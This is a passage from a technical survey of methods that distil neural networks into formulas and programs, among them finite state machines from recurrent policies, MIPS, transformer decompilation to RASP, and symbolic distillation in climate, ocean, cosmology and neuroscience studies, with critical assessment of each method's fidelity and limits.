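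The choice from the Pareto front can also be close. For one message of the pruned network under the $1/r^2$ law, the selected formula is a multiple of $m_2(\Delta x + 0.59\Delta y)/r^3$ plus a constant, with a score of 0.354. A simpler formula that gives $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ equal weight has twice the error but still scores 0.340. In the 2020 study, for a $1/r^2$ message in two dimensions, $-142m_2\Delta y/r^3$ scores 0.435 and a formula that also includes $\Delta x$ scores 0.417. The shorter formula has the right dependence on distance, but its error is almost nine times as large.

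## Tests in which a network is turned into a program

The formulas distilled from graph networks contain fitted constants, such as 0.9995 where the true law has 1, so they match their networks only approximately. An exact match is possible if a network works with a limited number of distinct states. Those states and the rules for moving between them form a program, whose output can be checked for an exact match with the network's on any given input.

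### Reading states off a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as its memory. At each step it computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the new input, $h_t$ the hidden state and $y_t$ the output. A finite state machine does the same job with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. To report whether it has seen an odd number of 1s, a machine needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing.

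*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simple way to get such a table from a network trained on this parity task. The procedure starts with the hidden state before any input, feeds in each possible symbol, and records each resulting hidden state as a new state of the machine. It then repeats this from every new state, counting hidden states that are too close to tell apart as one. The machine is complete once every transition leads to a state already recorded.

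This works if there are only a few possible inputs and the hidden states form tight groups. A network that plays a video game receives a picture at every step, so someone first has to decide which pictures count as the same input.

### Autoencoders with discrete codes

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, leave that decision to an autoencoder. Their "quantized bottleneck network" is an autoencoder that rounds each latent variable to −1, 0 or +1. Rounding is a step function, with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it would normally stop the encoder from learning. During training, the program therefore calculates slopes as if the rounding were not there. The last layer of the encoder also uses an unusual activation function,

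$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x).$$

Its slope at zero is $1.5 - 1.5 = 0$, so the curve is flat there and the encoder can keep a latent variable near 0. The ordinary tanh is steepest at zero, which makes the middle value hard to produce.

Koul and colleagues run a trained network, record its hidden states and the features it extracts from each picture, and train a separate autoencoder on each set. They then insert both autoencoders into the network, so that the features and hidden states pass through a discrete code. The autoencoders do not rebuild their inputs perfectly, so the network may now play differently. If it does, further training moves its action probabilities back towards those of the original network. This step improves fidelity because it trains the network to match the original rather than to raise the game score.

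Running the modified network produces a table of transitions, and a standard algorithm then merges states to make the machine as small as possible.

Koul and colleagues first tested this on problems where they knew the correct machine. In three artificial environments, with four autoencoder sizes each, they recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 cases. They also tested two autoencoder sizes on each of the seven Tomita grammars, which are rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s, and 11 of the 14 extracted machines were the smallest possible. Two of the three misses came from a grammar that accepts a string if its numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three. Three states are enough, but the extracted machines had 11 and 12, and the original network was only 99% accurate. The third miss, on another grammar, depended on the size of the code. An autoencoder with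 eight latent variables produced a machine with 115 states, while one with 16 produced the correct four.

### Small machines for Atari games

For six Atari games, nobody knew what the machines should look like. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of autoencoder sizes.

| Game | Original score | Score with discrete codes | States after merging | Distinct observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
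| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In Breakout and Space Invaders, the autoencoders reconstructed some rare situations badly. For example, after clearing the first board in Breakout, a player has to press the fire button to continue. The modified network never presses it and runs out of time. Because this situation is rare, reconstructing it badly hardly affects the average reconstruction error, but the network loses almost half the score.

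The small machines seem easy to interpret. The Freeway and Bowling machines each have a single observation, so those networks' actions don't depend on the screen. In Freeway the network always moves up, and in Bowling it plays a fixed sequence of moves. In Pong, the observation alone determines the next state, and Koul and colleagues conclude that this network makes no real use of its memory.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that merging states can be misleading. Before merging, one of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states and no decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. It was a long fixed sequence of moves. After merging, it had 19 states, all of them decision points. Both machines reproduce the recorded games, but the merged one appears to react constantly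 to the screen.

This can happen because the transition table is mostly empty. The network meets most observations in only one or a few states, so the algorithm can merge any states whose entries don't conflict, and the next move then has to depend on the observations. This probably also explains the Pong result. One of the Pong machines from 2018 had 373 states and 372 observations before merging, so nearly every observation occurred at only one moment of the game. Each observation would then determine the next move whether or not the network used its memory.

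Danesh and colleagues therefore worked with the unmerged machines. They collapsed the stretches without decisions, which in Pong left one decision point with three branches. The choice of branch depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. They then deleted branches one at a time and kept each deletion that did not lower the score. In all seven Atari games they tried, this removed every decision point without any loss of score.

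The games were deterministic, so a fixed list of moves can always work. The networks may have reacted to the screen, but the result shows that they didn't need to for their scores. The pruned machine behaves differently from the network wherever a deleted branch would have applied, so it is less faithful to the network even though it plays equally well.

Tasks with random variation gave mixed results. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, a machine with four states and two decision points kept the maximum score, and its decisions depended sensibly on the pole's angle and speed. In a spacecraft-landing task, the two pruned machines still had 184 and 230 decision points and more than 1,300 states each. In randomised versions of the Atari games, different rounds passed through mostly different states, so there was no compact machine to interpret.

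### How MIPS gets from a network to Python

A table with a thousand states can be exact but explain very little, so MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) looks for formulas that generate the table. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (*Opening the AI black box*, 2024) designed it for recurrent networks that process bits or whole numbers. It goes from training data to a Python program without human help.

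MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. Five settings determine a network's size: the number of hidden values, and the width and depth of $f$ and of $g$. They allow about 75 million combinations, which MIPS ranks from simple to complex. It trains five networks at a time and moves up the ranking until one gets all 65,536 examples in a test batch right. It then searches back down for the smallest size that still succeeds. For tasks such as "output the number from three steps ago", the smallest network had four hidden values, as many as it needs to store the current number and the three before it.

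Next, MIPS simplifies the weights. Suppose the update is linear, $h_t = Wh_{t-1} + Vx_t + b$. For any invertible matrix $A$, the new hidden state $h'_t = Ah_t$ obeys

$$h'_t = (AWA^{-1})\,h'_{t-1} + AV\,x_t + Ab,$$

and the output network can undo $A$. This is the same freedom of coordinates that makes formulas for an autoencoder's latent variables ambiguous, but MIPS takes advantage of it by choosing an $A$ that gives simple weights. It aims for the Jordan normal form, in which each hidden value depends on itself and at most one neighbour (or, for rotations, on a partner). A fully diagonal form, in which each value depends only on itself, would be simpler still, but it cannot describe a memory that passes each number along from one slot to the next. Further steps clear unneeded entries from $V$ and $b$. Finally, MIPS rounds every weight that lies within 0.01 of a whole number.

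These steps can greatly change the final program. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without them produced lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With them, it produced a program that stores the last five numbers in five variables and adds them up in one line.

### Finding bits and whole numbers in the hidden states

After simplification, the hidden states are still lists of decimal numbers. MIPS has to work out which bits or whole numbers they stand for.

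If the hidden states stand for $b$ bits, they form $2^b$ clusters. MIPS tries every way of assigning bit strings to clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are $(2^b)!$ ways, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This growth may explain why MIPS succeeded on the parity of the last three bits, which needs eight states, but failed on the parity of the last four, which needs 16.

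If the hidden states stand for whole numbers, they lie on an evenly spaced grid, or lattice. Suppose a single hidden value takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides all of them is 1.5. Therefore

$$(1.7,\ 3.2,\ 6.2,\ 7.7) = 1.5 \times (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2.$$

Michaud and colleagues call this an integer autoencoder. The encoder turns 6.2 into 4, and the decoder turns 4 back into $1.5 \times 4 + 0.2 = 6.2$, but neither is a neural network. The lattice also includes 4.7, which corresponds to the integer 3 but never occurred in the data. A formula that fits the integers can therefore predict what happens at that point, while a lookup table would have no entry for it.

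Noise in real hidden states makes exact division unreliable. If two gaps measure 3.02 and 1.48 instead of 3.0 and 1.5, the largest number that divides both is 0.02, which would put lattice points almost everywhere. MIPS therefore stops dividing when the remainder falls below a threshold. It tries many thresholds and keeps the lattice that gives the shortest description of the data, counting both the size of the integers and the leftover error. With several hidden values, the lattice can be slanted and stretched, and MIPS applies the same method to the areas or volumes of its cells.

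The functions $f$ and $g$ are now lookup tables of bits or integers, ready for symbolic regression. For bits, MIPS can always write a correct formula by listing the rows whose output is 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on their sum and keeps the shorter one. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients, then every expression of up to six symbols.

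### A recovered adder and a falling body

For the addition of two binary numbers, ten thousand hidden states formed four clusters, which stand for two bits. One is the output digit and the other is the carry. Slightly shortened and with clearer names, the program that MIPS found is:

```
carry = 0
for i in range(10):
    digit  = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
    carry  = (carry + s[i] + t[i]) > 1
    output.append(digit)
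```

The symbol `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The program starts with the lowest digit, as in addition on paper. To add 3 and 1, it reads 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, outputs 0 and carries 1, outputs 0 and carries 1 again, and then outputs 1. The result, 0, 0, 1, is 4 in binary with the lowest digit first. The network learned this method, which engineers call a ripple-carry adder, from examples of correct sums.

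Another task resembles the physics tests in earlier sections. At each step, a force $x$ acts on a body, gravity subtracts 1 from it, and the network must output the body's position. The program has two variables, which start at $a = 72$ and $b = 513$:

$$a \leftarrow a - x + 1, \qquad b \leftarrow b - a + x + 71, \qquad \text{output } b - 513.$$

Both updates use the old value of $a$. The constants look arbitrary, but substituting $v = 72 - a$ and $p = b - 513$ gives

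$$v \leftarrow v + x - 1, \qquad p \leftarrow p + v,$$

where the second rule uses the new $v$. These are exactly the rules for speed and position that generated the data. The lattice leaves the starting point and direction of counting open, which is why 72 and 513 appear, but no coefficient is off by a few per cent as in the SINDy tests.

### The benchmark

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks and counted a task as solved only if the program was right on every test example. MIPS solved 32. In the version published in December 2024, Michaud and colleagues also list the kind of formula search that each task called for:

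| Search needed | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for bits | 15 | 10 |
| Linear formulas for integers | 18 | 17 |
| Other formulas for integers | 27 | 5 |
| None (beyond the method) | 2 | 0 |

The overall rate of about one half depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Fourteen of the 17 linear successes only add up recent numbers or repeat one of them. Michaud and colleagues also dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the benchmark measures how often MIPS can extract a program from a successful network, not how often the whole process works on a new problem.

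For comparison, Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024, and it solved 30. Both methods solved 19 tasks, MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts, and each prompt contained one example, a pair of input and output lists, whereas the networks trained on at least 40 million examples per run. Chance probably played a part too, since GPT-4 Turbo found the sum of the last four numbers but failed to find the sum of the last two. The comparison doesn't apply to today's far stronger language models, and they present MIPS as a proof of principle, not a competitor.

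### Noisy states and continuous memory

In one of the two main kinds of failure that Michaud and colleagues describe, the hidden states lie close to a lattice, but noise or a nonlinear distortion pushes a few of them to the wrong integer. The lookup table then contains a few wrong entries. This happened with the task of computing $|\text{current}| - |\text{previous}|$. A person could recognise the pattern and ignore the errors, but MIPS accepts only a formula that fits every row it checks. PySR would tolerate a few bad rows, but using it would mean giving up the requirement of an exact match.

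MIPS failed on the task of finding the most frequent number in a list because the networks stored continuous quantities instead of discrete states. A network could, for instance, keep a running average. With inputs of 0 or 1, the average can be 0, 1/2 or 1 after two steps, and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 after three. Longer sequences add more values, and the values are not evenly spaced. A lattice or a small set of clusters can't describe such a memory, although a formula with decimal numbers might.

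### What a proof about the program covers

Testing can show that a fitted equation was close on the examples tried, but researchers can sometimes prove whether an exact program is correct on every input.

Michaud and colleagues did this for the adder with Dafny, a programming language in which the programmer states what a program should do and an automated prover checks that it does. The proof uses the fact that, before the loop processes each position, the variable `carry` holds the correct carry from the earlier positions. This is true at the start, when the variable and the correct carry are both 0. If it is true at one position, the program's second line makes it true at the next.

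There are 1,048,576 pairs of ten-digit binary numbers, so a computer could also check this program by trying them all. With 64 digits there would be about $3 \times 10^{38}$ pairs, and only a proof would be practical. Michaud and colleagues write that they proved the adder correct for any binary numbers, but their code fixes the length at ten digits and discards the last carry. The argument about the carry should still work for any length. The researchers also translated the program into Dafny and annotated it by hand.

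The proof applies only to the translated program, so it establishes the program's accuracy but not its fidelity to the network. A test batch of 65,536 pairs includes at most about 6% of the possible inputs, and the network could still make mistakes on the rest.

### Programs from transformers

Today's large language models are transformers. In a transformer, each position in the sequence gathers information from earlier positions through an operation called attention, and small networks then process that information. There is no single hidden state that the model updates step by step. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports automaton-like states inside GPT-2 models of several sizes on state-tracking tasks, but extracting a complete program is harder than finding such states.

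*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to turn a transformer into a program by changing the transformer's design. Each step adds a new variable to a list instead of mixing its result into existing ones. Each attention unit copies one value from one earlier position, and each small network usually reads just two variables. Training begins with soft mixtures of these choices and gradually sharpens them until each unit makes a single choice. PySR can then fit each small network separately, which is easier with so few inputs. The paper reports results comparable to those of MIPS on the discrete tasks that both methods cover, and its method also handles continuous quantities. But like a SINDy autoencoder, it builds a new readable network and cannot explain an existing one.

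In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers of an ordinary design into RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. If the network's normalisation steps are linear, the translation can be exact, but the program is enormous because it has a separate variable for every path through the layers. The researchers then delete whatever hardly affects the output and replace learned matrices with simple rules where they can. For a network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three, which count how often each character appears and output the one with the highest count.

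The method worked mainly on networks that had learned a general rule. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of their algorithmic tasks, some networks handled the longer inputs, and these networks yielded short programs. Networks also passed this test on 14 formal languages, and they yielded short programs for nine of them. Networks that failed on longer inputs could not be reduced to short programs. Huang and colleagues use a looser standard than MIPS, counting a program as a success if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Such a program is evidence about how the network usually works, but a proof about the program would not carry over to the network.

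Formal checks on readable transformers have found errors that ordinary tests can miss. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes a program that correctly counts seven occurrences of a symbol but cannot give the answer, because seven is not among its output labels. These checks require so much computation that they are limited to small sets of inputs. A proof about a program also may not hold for the network it describes. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) addresses this by replacing an attention mechanism inside the transformer with a verified program that describes it, so the proof covers part of the running network.

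AI models can also write a network's weights directly, and such networks are much easier to turn back into code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the AI model Astra wrote a network that plays Breakout, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, translated it into Python that matched it in every game state. Two other translations, made from the weights and the game's specifications without running the network, showed that it ignores the bricks. But Astra had set only 4% of the weights, while a network trained in the usual way on the same game used nearly all of them, so the result is little evidence that the same approach would work on a trained black box.

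*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses programs to approximate parts of trained language models. A language model writes Python functions that predict where an attention unit will attend, and the best functions replace the units. Replacing a quarter of the units raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. But in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, switching off the same units did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. Up to that point, the small loss mainly shows that the model hardly needed those units.

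## Applications where the right equation is unknown

Most of the tests so far had a correct formula or program to compare the result with. Applications usually have none, so researchers rely on indirect checks, such as whether the formula forecasts well, whether it can replace the part it describes, and whether a second attempt agrees with the first. In *Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation*, Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues (2026) replace an autoencoder with equations and use several of these checks.

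### What a coarse climate model forgets

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells about 100 kilometres wide. Clouds and thunderstorms are smaller than these cells, so the model needs a formula or network, called a parameterization, to estimate their combined effect on each cell. Most parameterizations use only the cell's current state. But storms leave behind moist and dry patches and pools of cold air, which affect where and when the next storms form. The cell's averages don't show these patches, so two cells with identical averages can produce different amounts of rain.

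A cell's recent history contains some of the missing information. Schönfeld and colleagues compress this history, $X_{\text{past}}$, into a few latent variables $z$ with an autoencoder. A second network takes $z$ and the current state $x$ and predicts $B$, the effect of the small-scale processes. They train all the parts together with the loss

$$\ell = \alpha\,\text{MSE}(B, B^*) + (1 - \alpha)\,\text{MSE}(X_{\text{past}}, X^*_{\text{past}}),$$

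where MSE is the mean squared error, an asterisk marks the true values, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term makes the latent variables useful for predicting $B$, and the second makes the decoder rebuild the history from them. The prediction itself doesn't need a decoder, but Schönfeld and colleagues found that including one was important for making the latent variables' changes predictable.

They then freeze the encoder and look for an equation of the form

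$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(x, z).$$

With this equation, a climate model could update $z$ from the current weather without storing past states. The finished model doesn't need the encoder, though the second network remains a black box. A SINDy autoencoder, by contrast, still needs its encoder to turn measurements into latent variables.

### Checking whether an equation can exist

Compression discards information, so two different histories could give the same $z$ and the same $x$ but then change in different ways. No function $f$ could be right for both. A formula search on such data would be slow and would fail without showing why.

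Before searching for formulas, Schönfeld and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to predict $dz/dt$ from $x$ and $z$. They argue that if a flexible network cannot do this, a formula search certainly will not. They scored the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variance explained. Because this check is quick, they used it to choose between autoencoders with different numbers of latent variables. They paid particular attention to the worst-predicted variable, because its errors spread to the others through the shared equations.

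A low score is a good reason to change the autoencoder, provided the network trained properly. A high score is weaker evidence for keeping it, because it shows only that the rates of change are predictable, and the function may still be too complicated for a short formula. The check also tests only single steps from the encoder's own values, whereas the finished equation must run for days on its own output.

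Choosing an autoencoder this way favours networks that are easy to describe over those that predict best. Like joint training, it therefore does not help explain an existing network.

### A trial on a toy atmosphere

The first trial used the Lorenz-96 model, a simplified atmosphere with eight slow variables in a ring, each coupled to 32 fast ones. Its full equations are known, but no established equation describes a compressed memory of its past. The task was to predict the fast variables' effect on a slow variable from that slow variable alone. The encoder received the slow variable's last 1,000 values, which cover one time unit, or about five days of weather.

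The network check gave poor results with fewer than six latent variables. With six, the network explained 93.5% of the variance in the rates of change, and a linear equation explained 86%. That equation has at most 48 coefficients, while the encoder it replaces has about 33,000 parameters. Schönfeld and colleagues kept the coefficients fixed and retrained only the second network. They then ran the toy atmosphere for 50,000 time units with each version replacing the fast variables.

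The table shows how far the resulting distributions are from those of the full model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero is a perfect match). The second column covers the values of the slow variables, and the third covers the two wave patterns the system alternates between. The two columns are on different scales.

| Version | Divergence, values | Divergence, wave patterns |
|---|---|---|
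| Autoencoder | 0.007 | 13 |
| Linear equation | 0.009 | 24 |
| No memory, sees all eight slow variables | about 0.2 | 42 |
| No memory, sees one slow variable | about 0.2 | 174 |

The third version tests whether memory helps only because the history of one variable also contains information about its neighbours, as Takens's theorem implies. If so, a network that sees all eight variables should have done as well, but it did not.

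The linear equation keeps almost all of the autoencoder's advantage on the first measure but less on the second, where it slightly underestimates how often the rarer wave pattern occurs. In short forecasts, both versions with memory had their largest advantage over the memoryless network at five to ten days ahead, and the advantage disappeared after 15 to 20 days.

### Rainfall from a detailed simulation

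The second trial used output from a global weather simulation with a resolution of 2.5 kilometres, averaged over cells 80 kilometres wide. The inputs were temperature, humidity and heat flow at or near the surface, the total water vapour in the air column, and whether the cell was land or sea. The encoder compressed the previous five hours, in steps of 15 minutes, into four latent variables. The simulation covered 30 days in February, and the last four days served as the test set.

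A network without memory explained 52% of the variance in rainfall. The autoencoder raised this to 67%. The linear equation that replaced the autoencoder reached 62%, keeping about two-thirds of the gain.

The improvement is clearer in the timing of rainfall. Over tropical land, rain in the detailed simulation peaks at about 18:30 local solar time. The memoryless network put the peak at noon, when the simulation has a dip, because it tied rainfall too closely to the sun's heat. Many climate models have the same error. Sunshine helps to start storms, but they need hours to grow. Both versions with memory reproduced the evening peak and a smaller morning peak.

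Over tropical oceans, where rainfall varies little during the day, memory did not clearly improve the predictions. The network without memory had a smaller average error there than the two versions with memory, whose predictions were consistently too high or too low.

Errors in the training simulation also limit the formula's accuracy. Rain over tropical oceans peaks near midnight in the simulation but at about 06:00 in observations, so a formula that matched the simulation perfectly would put the peak about six hours too early.

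Schönfeld and colleagues tested the rainfall equation only on inputs from the detailed simulation, not inside a climate model. In a climate model, a wrong rainfall prediction would disturb the next hour's weather, and small errors could build up. The Lorenz-96 trial included this feedback, but in a far simpler system.

### The less faithful equation predicted better

For the rainfall trial, Schönfeld and colleagues compared two equations. The nonlinear one came from Qlattice, a program that, like PySR, builds formulas from basic operations.

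| Predictor of the latent variables' rates of change | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Neural network (the check) | 82% on average, 74% for the worst variable |
| Nonlinear equation | 65% |
| Linear equation | 50% |

The nonlinear equation reproduced the encoder's behaviour better. But both equations produced latent variables quite different from the encoder's, so Schönfeld and colleagues adapted the equations with roll-out training.

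In roll-out training, the program starts the equation from the encoder's latent variables and runs it forward for a short time. The second network turns the results into rainfall predictions, and training adjusts both the network and the constants in the equation to reduce the error. The program then resets the latent variables to the encoder's values for the next run. The runs get longer during training until a single run covers the whole period. Training on the whole period from the start gave worse results.

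After this training, the linear equation predicted rainfall better than the nonlinear one. This need not contradict the 65% and 50%, which measure single steps from the encoder's own values. During a roll-out, every error changes the starting point of the next step. A linear equation whose modes all decay damps old errors at a steady rate, but a nonlinear one may amplify them in some states. Outright instability does not explain the difference, because the nonlinear equation's errors did not grow over the 30 days.

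Schönfeld and colleagues attribute the result to the linear equation's greater flexibility during roll-out training. This is puzzling because they also describe Qlattice's formulas as more flexible, since those formulas have more adjustable constants. Perhaps the constants of a linear equation are easier to tune over long runs.

Roll-out training also adjusted the equation's constants to predict rainfall rather than to match the encoder, so the 50% describes only the equation before this training. The second network changed too, and could learn to correct for the equation's errors. The final 62% therefore shows that a simple equation can be nearly as useful as the encoder, but not that it accurately copies the encoder.

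It is also unclear how much the autoencoder contributed. One could start with random constants and train a linear equation on rainfall without an autoencoder. If that worked equally well, the result would have little to do with distillation. Schönfeld and colleagues suggest that more specialised methods could learn a linear equation directly.

### What the decay times show

Linear equations have the advantage that one can solve them. Take a single memory variable with $dz/dt = -kz + x$. Its solution is

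$$z(t) = e^{-kt}z(0) + \int_0^t e^{-k(t-s)}\,x(s)\,ds.$$

The first term is the starting value, which fades away. The second adds up the past weather, with less weight on what happened longer ago. A linear memory is therefore a kind of fading average, and its half-life, $\ln 2/k$, is the time after which an hour of weather counts half as much. With several variables, the solution splits into patterns called modes, each with its own half-life, and some modes also oscillate.

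In the rainfall equation, the half-lives range from about 50 minutes to 2.8 hours. In the slowest mode, the weather from 5.6 hours ago counts a quarter as much as the current weather. Because the starting values fade so quickly, a climate model could start the memory variables at zero and would never need the encoder. Schönfeld and colleagues tried this on the whole 30-day simulation and saw no drift in the errors.

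The half-lives are also easier to interpret than the coefficients. A different mixture of the four latent variables would change every coefficient but none of the half-lives.

They also agree with earlier research. One study found that convection takes a few hours to recover from a disturbance, and a climate scheme that Mapes and Neale proposed in 2011 includes a memory variable with a hand-set timescale of three hours. The agreement is encouraging, but the encoder received only five hours of history, so a memory lasting a few hours was already the likely outcome.

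### Two equations for the same ocean

When the correct equation is unknown, one can still check whether different studies of the same data find the same equation. This comparison is possible for sea-surface temperature, using 1,400 weekly maps from 1992 to 2019, each with 44,219 ocean points.

Gao, Williams and Kutz (2025), in *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators*, trained a network called SINDy-SHRED on these maps. It is a close relative of the autoencoder that receives a year of readings from 250 random points, compresses them into three latent variables, and rebuilds the whole map. A SINDy equation takes part in the training. The result was

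$$\dot z_1 = 4.68z_2 - 2.37z_3, \quad \dot z_2 = -3.10z_1 + 3.25z_3, \quad \dot z_3 = 2.72z_1 - 5.55z_2.$$

The solution has an oscillation with a period of about one year, plus a mode that doubles every 45 years. Gao and colleagues interpret the growing mode as global warming.

Zhang, Li and Carvalho (2026), in *Fast and principled equation discovery from chaos to climate*, used the same network and data but fitted the final equation with a different statistical method. Their published equation also has a yearly cycle (period 1.01 years), but its third mode shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 1.25 years, so the equation contains nothing resembling a warming trend.

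The growing mode is also doubtful because its growth may come from the form of the equations. In a linear system, the growth rates of all the modes add up to the sum of the coefficients that link each variable to itself. The equations of Gao and colleagues have no such terms, so the rates must add up to zero. The oscillation accounts for two modes, each decaying at 0.0076 per year, so the third must grow at 0.0153 per year regardless of how the ocean behaves. A small change, from 4.68 to 4.61, would also turn the growth into a very slow decay.

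The yearly cycle is reliable, but nobody needed a neural network to find the seasons. Both groups mainly checked their equations by forecasting. Gao and colleagues report an average error of 0.57 °C over 318 weeks of test data. Zhang and colleagues went further and repeated the training 150 times with different random points:

- 107 of the 150 networks rebuilt the test maps with a relative error below 5%.
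- For 82 of these 107, the new method gave an equation that stayed close to the latent variables when it ran forward.
- Standard SINDy managed this for 64 of the 107.

These counts are good evidence that the new fitting method is more stable. They are weaker evidence on whether the equations agree with each other, because Zhang and colleagues print only one of them, as a representative case. *T-SHRED* (2025), which applies a related design to the same data, also gives latent equations from a single random start. Comparing the forecasts with one that simply repeats the average year would be a useful further test, because these equations mostly describe the yearly cycle.

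### Good forecasts from a wrong friction law

SINDy-SHRED also provides an example in which part of the right equation is known. Gao and colleagues filmed a rod swinging from a nail in a wall. Gravity should contribute a sine term, but the friction between rod and nail has no textbook formula. They found

$$\ddot z = -10.87\sin z + 0.48\sin\dot z - 0.06\dot z^3 + 0.17\dot z^2.$$

As a check, SINDy-SHRED predicted the video over 275 frames with a mean squared error of 0.0105, compared with 0.0148 for the best of four other video models. In the later frames, only its predictions still showed a clear pendulum.

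One of the three terms in $\dot z$ that Gao and colleagues describe as complex damping, $0.48\sin\dot z$, has the wrong sign for friction. When the rod moves slowly, this term is close to $0.48\dot z$, which pushes in the direction of motion, and the other two terms are too small to counteract it. Under this equation, a rod hanging almost still would swing more and more widely until the cubic term stopped the growth. Rescaling the latent variable can't make this unstable resting state stable. The equation can therefore fit a video of a rod in full swing and still be wrong about motion near rest.

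They also tested the method on an existing 11-second video of dyed water flowing past a cylinder. With four latent variables, the equation followed two of them for about seven seconds and the other two for about four. The predicted video remained stable after 1,000 frames, but the real one has only about 330, so the later frames can't be checked against it.

### A formula for dark energy

Piras and Lombriser (2023), in *A representation learning approach to probe for dynamical dark energy*, put a formula directly in the encoder's place. Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. A common model describes it by the ratio of its pressure to its energy density,

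$$w(a) = w_0 + (1 - a)\,w_a,$$

where $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today. The standard theory has $w_0 = -1$ and $w_a = 0$.

One study simulated how matter clumps together for 100,000 combinations of two dark energy parameters and five other cosmological parameters. A variational autoencoder compressed the resulting spectra, each made up of 1,600 numbers, into a single latent variable $A$. The decoder received $A$ and the five other parameters. Although the model describes dark energy with two parameters, one latent variable was enough to reproduce 95% of the spectra within the expected error of a future sky survey.

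A formula with 1,600 inputs would have been hopeless. But since Piras and Lombriser had generated the data, they knew $w_0$ and $w_a$ for every case and could use those two numbers as inputs instead. PySR returned

$$A = w_0^2 - 1 + e^{\cos 1} + \frac{1}{w_0}\,e^{w_a + \cos w_0}.$$

Replacing the encoder with this formula directly tested how useful the formula is and where it stops working. The errors for some spectra reached five times the expected survey error, but on a narrower range of parameters, 95% of the predictions stayed within twice that error.

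Piras and Lombriser also repeated the analysis with a different program for generating the spectra. One latent variable was again enough. PySR found a different formula, though the old one still fitted reasonably well. The form of the formula is therefore not a stable result, and it would be a mistake to look for physical meaning in the cosine of $w_0$.

The contour lines are more informative, because rescaling the latent variable would change the formula but not which dark-energy models share a value. The formula is zero for the standard theory and for every model that the network treats as equivalent to it. These models lie almost on a straight line, $w_a = -3(1 + w_0)$. Every model on this line has $w = -1$ when the universe was two-thirds of its present size. Piras and Lombriser point out that the direction of this contour agrees with earlier results from a simpler theory of how matter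 clumps, which is stronger support than the fit alone.

Later cosmological work often stops before deriving a formula. *One latent to fit them all* (2025), for example, compresses the effects of black holes and exploding stars in 5,072 simulations into two latent variables and interprets these variables by their correlations with the simulations' settings.

### Brain activity and learning

In neuroscience, *Modelling low-dimensional interacting brain networks reveals organising principle in human cognition* describes a variational autoencoder that compresses the activity of 62 brain regions into latent variables. The researchers fitted equations for coupled oscillators to these variables and compared models with 5 to 12 latent variables. They chose the form of the equations beforehand, so the data determined only the connections between the oscillators. A good fit would not show that the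 brain's activity follows these equations rather than others.

In *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) did not assume the form of the equation in advance. Their network has a hidden variable for a learner's level of skill, which nobody can measure, though it is not an autoencoder. They trained it on practice records from Lumosity, a brain-training platform, and distilled formulas for how skill grows with practice.

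Before using real data, the researchers tested the method on simulated learners whose skill followed laws they had chosen. It recovered these laws at low noise. At a noise level of 0.1, with scores from 0 to 1, it began to confuse power laws with exponentials for one of the two skills. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a power law or an exponential describes the effect of practice, and the method may not be able to settle that question if real scores are about as noisy.

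On the Lumosity data, Liu and colleagues report that their formulas fit better than the classical power and exponential laws, even after they tuned those laws' constants. But they measured fit against skill levels estimated by their own network. The comparison therefore shows which formula best matches the network, and the distilled formulas had an advantage because the search selected them for that match.

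## Experiments on language models and other large networks

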